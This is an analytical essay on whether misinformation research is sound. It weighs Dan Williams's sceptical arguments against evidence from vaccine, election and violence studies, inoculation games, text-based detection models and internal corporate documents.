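An earlier study, DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007), compared towns whose cable companies had added Fox by 2000 with similar towns whose companies had not. Between the presidential elections of 1996 and 2000, the Republican vote share rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in the towns with Fox. Williams cites this study as evidence that Fox is biased, but its main finding is that Fox changed votes. If only demand mattered, people in towns without Fox would have found the same justifications elsewhere, yet evidently many did not.

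These studies measure the effect of a whole channel, which broadcasts opinions, jokes and accurate stories along with false claims, so they can't isolate the effect of the falsehoods. Figures on deaths can't isolate it either. Republican and Democratic voters in Ohio and Florida died at equal rates before the pandemic, but once everyone could get a vaccine, excess death rates were up to 43% higher among Republicans. This shows how dangerous it can be to refuse a vaccine, but not why people refused.

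In a 2024 study in Science, Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand did separate falsehoods from other content. In experiments with 18,725 people, they measured how headlines about COVID-19 vaccines changed intentions to get vaccinated. They then used crowdsourced ratings and machine learning to predict the effect of 13,206 vaccine links that circulated on Facebook in early 2021, and combined those predictions with data on how many people saw each link.

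According to MIT Sloan (2024), misleading content that fact-checkers had not flagged was less persuasive than flagged misinformation but reached far more people. Much of the unflagged content came from mainstream news outlets. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* contrasts a false post about microchips in the vaccine with an accurate article about a healthy young person who died after getting it. The researchers estimated that flagged falsehoods lowered the average American user's intention to get vaccinated by about 0.05 percentage points, while unflagged sceptical content lowered it by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much. An exploratory calculation suggested that as many as three million more Americans might have got vaccinated had they not seen the unflagged content.

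Both sides can use this study. It supports Williams on fabricated content, which did little harm overall because so few people saw it. The large effect of the unflagged stories also fits his view, since he told Mounk that misinformation in the broad sense is "quite impactful" and gave accurate reports of vaccine-related deaths as his example. But researchers who worry about misinformation can point out that false headlines did persuade people who saw them, more strongly than accurate ones did, and that 2.28 points is a lot for content that supposedly only justifies what people already think. However, the estimate has the weakness that Adams and colleagues complain of, because the experiments measured people's intentions after they read a headline, and the figure of three million depends on how many of those intentions would have led to a vaccination.

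### Evidence from violence and elections

In India in 2018, false rumours about child kidnappers spread through WhatsApp groups and incited at least 16 lynchings, which killed 29 innocent people. Fear of strangers and distrust of the police may have made the rumours easier to believe. But the mobs attacked particular people at particular times because they believed the rumours, and it is hard to see how the killings would have happened otherwise. Williams's claims are mainly about Western democracies, so the case doesn't contradict him directly, but it shows how much his conclusion may depend on working police forces and on news sources that people can check.

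The 2020 American presidential election is harder to interpret. Arceneaux and Truex (2022) found that nearly 75% of Republicans considered the result legitimate on election day, but only about 40% did a few days later, after Trump had stepped up his false claims of fraud. In August 2023 nearly 70% of Republican voters still questioned Joe Biden's win. The polls alone can't separate the effect of Trump's claims from the effect of his defeat. Nobody yet knew who had won on election day, and the claims and the news of the defeat then reached Republicans at almost the same time. Losing voters usually trust a result less than winning ones.

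In an experiment after the 2018 midterm elections, Berlinski and colleagues (2021) showed some Americans unsubstantiated claims of voter fraud. Those who saw the claims had less confidence in elections afterwards, and corrections from mainstream sources did not measurably restore it. The loss of confidence was mainly among Republicans and people who approved of Trump, and the claims did not reduce support for democracy itself. An effect concentrated among people with a motive to accept the claims is what one would expect if Williams and his critics each describe part of the process.

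Politicians then used the belief they had helped to create. When Congress met to certify the result on 6 January 2021, Senator Ted Cruz cited a poll in which 39% of the public thought the election had been "rigged". Representative Jim Jordan said that 60 million Americans thought it had been stolen. This is an example of the circle that Tay and colleagues describe, in which false claims produce doubt and the doubt becomes an argument for acting on the claims.

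Mercier and van der Linden disagreed about why people stormed the Capitol. Van der Linden asked why anyone would have done so without believing that the election had been stolen. Mercier answered that the rioters already had strong views about Trump and that the media told them what they wanted to hear, so false reports mattered only "at the margin". Even if he is right about their loyalties, he hasn't explained the timing. Millions of people supported Trump just as strongly in other years without attacking the Capitol. A specific false story gave the rioters a place to go, a date and a reason to think that force was justified.

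False claims can also have political effects without changing anyone's beliefs. Tay and colleagues note that a Republican who correctly spots nonsense from a Democrat may come to dislike Democrats more, and vice versa. The New York University researchers who wrote in Noema make a related point about the false story Trump spread in 2024 that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating cats and dogs. Journalists debunked it quickly and thoroughly. JD Vance defended the story as a way to get media attention, and the fact-checks probably helped with that by adding to the coverage of immigration.

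## Whether misinformation can be identified and studied neutrally

In early 2024 Williams argued in his newsletter that there can't be a neutral science of misleading content. His argument is a dilemma about definitions:

1. Researchers can define misinformation narrowly, as clear falsehood, or broadly, so that it includes subtler ways of misleading people.
2. On the narrow definition, misinformation is fairly rare in Western democracies and is largely a symptom of other problems.
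3. On the broad definition, it is everywhere. Deciding what counts then takes contested value judgements, and a knowledge of each subject that misinformation experts do not specially have.
4. Researchers therefore either study a minor problem or claim an authority that they lack.

In a passage that The Daily Declaration quotes, Williams calls the broad concept "expansive, amorphous, and value-laden".

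The evidence for the second premise is mixed. Fabricated news from disreputable websites is rare, but false claims elsewhere may not be, and some of them do harm. Some of Williams's opponents nearly grant the third premise. Allen and Rand write in Scientific American that people will almost never universally agree on what misinformation is. They still conclude that universities should protect the academics who study it. Williams concludes that nobody should trust those academics to decide what counts as misinformation.

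### True statements that mislead

The gender pay gap is one of Williams's examples of highbrow misinformation. A fact-checker may find nothing wrong with the figure for the average pay gap, even in a story that uses it misleadingly. In Persuasion, Williams recalls a television interview in which the psychologist Jordan Peterson pointed out that the average doesn't compare people in the same job. The interview went viral, and many people Williams spoke to afterwards, especially men, felt that politicians and the media had lied to them.

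Another of his examples is a 2020 Home Office report on groups who sexually exploit children in Britain, which stated that the offenders' ethnicity was in line with that of the general population. The media and other official reports repeated this. Baroness Casey's later review found that in two-thirds of cases nobody had recorded the perpetrators' ethnicity, so the data could not support the statement. This is more a claim without evidence than a true fact badly framed, and a careful fact-checker using the narrow definition might have caught it.

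Williams attributes highbrow misinformation to the shared outlook of the people who produce it. Graduates, who staff universities, newspapers and government departments, have become more culturally progressive over the past two decades. Such institutions normally correct individual bias because colleagues are good at spotting each other's mistakes. When nearly everyone has the same bias, few people notice it, and those who do may suffer socially for mentioning it. Some professionals also think a misleading message is harmless if it makes people take climate change or racism seriously. Williams answers that almost everyone who misleads others believes their cause is good, and that the resulting loss of public trust will do more harm than the message does good.

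Williams still defends the institutions, and the British abuse scandal shows why. When Elon Musk took it up, nearly all his real evidence came from government reports and professional journalists. In *On Highbrow Misinformation*, the newsletter version of the essay, Williams chooses the word "highbrow" over the writer Matt Yglesias's phrase "elite misinformation" because Musk and Trump are plainly members of an elite, and he does not mean their falsehoods.

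The essay is hard to reconcile with the dilemma. To call a news story highbrow misinformation, Williams has to judge that it misleads, and his judgements are as open to dispute as anyone's. For example, he says mainstream reporting encourages the mistaken belief that fossil fuel companies receive vast state subsidies. Economists disagree about whether untaxed pollution counts as a subsidy, and the total is several times larger if it does. Williams also chose the examples himself. As he says, they all favour progressive causes, but they can't show that the institutions' errors lean that way overall without a count of misleading stories of every kind.

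Williams could reply that he is taking part in an argument and doesn't claim to be measuring anything scientifically. That is fair, but he would be conceding that people can often tell when a true statement misleads. In the pay gap case, a researcher could even test whether the article misleads by giving it to people and then asking them what a man and a woman in the same job earn. The researcher's values would still affect which articles were chosen for testing.

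### What the experts agree on

Williams's point about shared outlooks applies to misinformation researchers too. The Daily Declaration reproduces figures from a survey of 150 misinformation experts, in which 126 placed themselves left of centre, 15 in the centre, seven slightly right of centre and none further right. Their politics don't make their findings wrong, but if Williams is right about how institutions catch errors, a group like this will be slower to notice misleading content that suits the left.

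The experts in the survey agreed that pseudoscience and conspiracy theories are misinformation and that satire is not. They disagreed about propaganda, clickbait headlines and hyperpartisan news, and about whether the speaker's intentions matter. Their agreement ended roughly where content stops being plainly false, as one would expect from Williams's dilemma. A textbook chapter, *Defining Misinformation*, adds that false stories are not always harmful.

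Williams thinks misinformation research has itself misled people. He points to the 2018 study of fact-checked stories on Twitter, which other researchers and the media took to show that falsehood in general spreads faster than truth. That interpretation is a fairly good example of misinformation under the broad definition.

### Teaching people to recognise manipulation

If misleading content had a recognisable form, researchers could identify it without judging each claim. Van der Linden's work on inoculation relies on roughly this assumption. The social psychologist William McGuire invented inoculation after the Korean War as a defence against brainwashing. Some of van der Linden's early experiments followed McGuire by warning people about misleading claims on one topic, climate change. Later he and his colleagues tried to protect people against misinformation on any topic by teaching them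 to recognise six techniques, known by the acronym DEPICT: discrediting critics, playing on emotion, polarising people, impersonating a trusted source, alleging a conspiracy, and trolling. In their online game *Bad News*, the player acts as a fake-news tycoon and earns a badge for mastering each technique.

Williams accepts that a warning about a particular false claim may help. In Boston Review, he objects to the idea that misinformation in general has a "DNA" that people can learn to recognise, because reliable sources also use the techniques that supposedly mark misinformation. Van der Linden's book tries to discredit people who spread misinformation, Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech is highly emotional, and feminists and anti-racists have pushed people away from the political centre. Some claims of conspiracy are also true, as when senior members of the Catholic Church conspired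 to hide child abuse. Cherry-picking works so well because each fact is real and the audience can't see what the writer left out.

Williams is right that none of these techniques proves a claim false, but they can still be useful clues. An email that urgently demands money may be genuine, but it is still sensible to check it before paying. Williams also leaves out impersonation and trolling. Impersonation is probably the best clue of the six, because a website that poses as a newspaper deceives its readers about the story's source, whether or not the story is true.

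Early experiments were a poor guide because many measured only how much misinformation people caught. Williams imagines someone who judges ten headlines, five of them false. Before the training, this person calls all ten true, and afterwards calls all ten false. The share of false headlines caught rises from 0% to 100%, but the person still judges only five of the ten correctly, having become more suspicious without learning to tell true from false.

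Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, checked whether this had happened in five earlier studies of *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!* They used a method that separates discernment from a general tendency to answer "false". Participants had rated headlines on a scale, so the researchers could treat each point on the scale in turn as the cut-off for "true" and count how many true and fake headlines passed. Plotting one count against the other gives a curve, and the area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen true headline gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen fake one. This area does not change if someone only becomes more suspicious of everything. The games made people more likely to call any headline false, and did not improve discernment where the true and fake headlines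 were comparable.

Proponents of inoculation, including Lewandowsky and van der Linden, replied with the same kind of analysis on more data. Their paper, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori et al., 2025), pooled 33 experiments, with 37,025 participants in total, in a Bayesian model. It found that both games and videos improved discernment, and that participants did not become more suspicious overall.

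In *Helping people spot misinformation*, Stafford writes that the new analysis moved him back towards thinking that inoculation works. He hesitates because all 33 experiments came from the proponents' own research group, so they may share a flaw that adding more of them would not remove. He also cites an independent 2024 study, with its own data, that found more scepticism but no better discernment.

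One possible flaw is the choice of headlines, which Williams had already criticised. In one early test, the two accurate headlines were about Trump wanting a border wall and Britain's planned departure from the EU. Everyone knew about both, so even a very suspicious participant would have called them true. Van der Linden's team wrote the misleading items themselves, such as a tweet blaming rich bankers for manipulating the price of Bitcoin, to illustrate the six techniques. People who have just learned the techniques should do well on such items. No statistical method can show whether they would do as well on real misinformation that may not use the techniques, or on real news that does use them.

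*A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) draws its list of persuasion techniques from 214,646 claims that fact-checkers had examined in 51 languages. Appeals to authority and to emotion each appeared in about 65% of the claims, though this doesn't show how often accurate claims use them. In an experiment with 749 American adults, some participants learned the techniques and also read a reminder that persuasive language doesn't prove a claim false. All participants rated how believable true and false claims were, from 1 to 7. The gap between ratings of true and false claims was 0.23 points wider among people given both the lesson and the reminder than among those given neither, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For unfamiliar claims, the gap was 0.42 points wider, with an uncertainty range of 0.03 to 0.80. Belief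 in the true claims did not fall.

Williams's fear that such training breeds cynicism therefore did not come true among these participants, but the benefit was small and uncertain. OpenAI's GPT-4o had written the false claims, so the results may not apply to false claims written by people. Guo and colleagues also gave the techniques to two AI models. One of them, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, became worse at telling true claims from false ones when given the techniques without the reminder, because it rated the true ones lower. With the reminder, it did much better than before. This gives Williams some support, because the techniques helped this model only when the reminder included his point that they don't settle whether a claim is true.

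### Fingerprints in the text

Lewandowsky and his colleagues argue that misinformation leaves "fingerprints" that both people and computers can detect. Carrasco-Farré's *The fingerprints of misinformation* used 92,112 news articles to compare factual news with clickbait, conspiracy theories, fake news, hate speech, junk science and rumours. The misinformation was simpler to read and ten times more likely to rely on negative emotion. Some of that difference comes from the choice of categories, since hate speech is full of negative emotion by definition. The experts in the survey also disagreed about whether clickbait is misinformation.

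*Do You Speak Disinformation?* (2024) combined many such features in a computer model that detects deceptive articles. Lewandowsky and his colleagues cite it as evidence that the best models are right more than 83% of the time. The meaning of such a figure depends on who labelled the training articles, and how. Checking thousands of articles one by one is slow, so many researchers label them by publisher. Wirtschafter (2024) objects that this wrongly assumes low-quality publishers rarely post anything true. A model trained on such labels may be recognising a publisher's style. If fact-checkers supply the labels instead, the model inherits any bias in which claims they chose to check.

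The linguistic clues also vary by topic. *Variation between credible and non-credible news across topics* (2024) compared articles on the economy, entertainment, health, science and sport, and found that different features of language separated credible from deceptive news in each. A model that works on celebrity gossip may therefore do badly on articles about vaccines. It would probably also miss the pay gap story, because a reporter can write that story in calm prose.

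Even with perfect labels, a model would be unreliable at flagging misinformation where falsehoods are rare. Suppose it correctly classifies 83% of false items and 83% of accurate ones, and that 5% of the items people see are false. Out of 1,000 items, it would flag about 42 of the 50 false ones and about 162 of the 950 accurate ones, so only about one flagged item in five would be false. If 1% of items were false, the figure would be about one in 21. A platform that deleted everything the model flagged would remove far more accurate items than false ones. The model could still save fact-checkers time, because a flagged item is about four times as likely to be false as one picked at random from the 1,000.

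### Proving an intention to deceive

Lewandowsky and his colleagues also show that researchers can sometimes prove disinformation by comparing what people say in public with what they say elsewhere. Internal documents show that tobacco companies knew by the 1950s and 1960s that smoking was linked to lung cancer, though they kept disputing the link in public. An American court later held them liable under racketeering law. On the day most networks called the 2020 election for Biden, Trump's lawyer Rudy Giuliani told reporters that it was "an absolute fraud". Ten days later he told a federal judge, "This is not a fraud case." Fox News paid $787.5 million to settle a lawsuit over its claims about rigged voting machines, after emails showed that senior executives and hosts had not believed the claims.

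This evidence avoids Williams's dilemma better than the fingerprints do. Much of the tobacco industry's deception consisted of exaggerating scientific uncertainty, which is hard to refute one sentence at a time. The documents show in the companies' own words that they were misleading people, so the verdict doesn't depend on a researcher's politics. The harm was also enormous, which makes it odd to treat the deception as a symptom of something else.

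But the method is slow, because internal documents usually come out in court, years after people have come to believe the claim. It also identifies only people who know they are misleading others. Many journalists who write misleading stories about the pay gap presumably believe them, as does the parent who forwards a rumour about vaccines. Lewandowsky and his colleagues acknowledge that fact-checkers struggle with people who use true statements to create a false impression, and they leave the problem to future research.

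### Truth and the right to judge it

Lewandowsky and his colleagues call the doubts about identifying misinformation "post-modern", and compare them to the view that claims to knowledge only express political interests. The label doesn't fit Williams. In Boston Review he writes that whether fraud invalidated the 2020 election "depends on the world", and he thinks that people need scientific research and careful reporting to find such things out. He doubts that misinformation researchers have the knowledge and impartiality to judge every subject. The label also fits poorly for some of the critics they do name, such as Acerbi, Altay and Mercier, whose simulation assumes that news divides into reliable items and misinformation.

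Lewandowsky and his colleagues accept that some disputes have no neutral answer, which narrows their disagreement with Williams. They discuss COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will commit another crime. Its critics found that among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had wrongly rated Black people as high-risk more than twice as often as white people. The makers replied that Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend. Both statements were correct. When the groups reoffend at different rates, a program that makes mistakes can't be fair in both senses at once. Lewandowsky and his colleagues say it would be wrong to accuse either side of misinformation.

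A newspaper that reported only one of these statistics would still mislead its readers. An editor would need to know about risk prediction to notice, and general expertise in misinformation would not help much. This is the third premise of Williams's dilemma. It implies only that a statistician is better placed to judge the story than a specialist in fake news, not that nobody can judge it.

Research on crowds partly answers the charge of political bias. When researchers average many ordinary people's ratings of news sources, the result agrees fairly well with professional ratings, even though Democrats and Republicans differ. The crowd has to be politically balanced, which is hard to ensure when volunteers choose what to check, as they do on X. Even a balanced crowd can be wrong, especially about technical subjects or claims that both parties want to believe.

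### Proposals for narrower research

Several researchers have responded to the difficulty of defining misinformation by asking their colleagues to claim less. Zeng and Brennen (2023), in *Misinformation*, think a single theory of misinformation is neither possible nor desirable, but they want definitions clear enough for comparison. Without these, researchers can't measure the size of the problem and may overstate or understate it. *Misinformed about misinformation* recommends that researchers specify which kind of content they studied and how far the results apply to other kinds. It also asks them to disclose the assumptions that lead them to call some content misleading and some people misled.

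The vaccine study by Allen, Watts and Rand already works somewhat in this way. They estimated each headline's effect on people's intentions, so they did not need to decide whether an accurate report of a death after vaccination was misleading. The study still contains a value judgement, that lower vaccination is bad, but readers can see that judgement and accept the measurements even if they reject it. Williams's dilemma has much less force against research of this kind, because nobody has to decide what is misleading. A platform also can't use such research to decide what to delete, since some of the reports that most discouraged vaccination were true.
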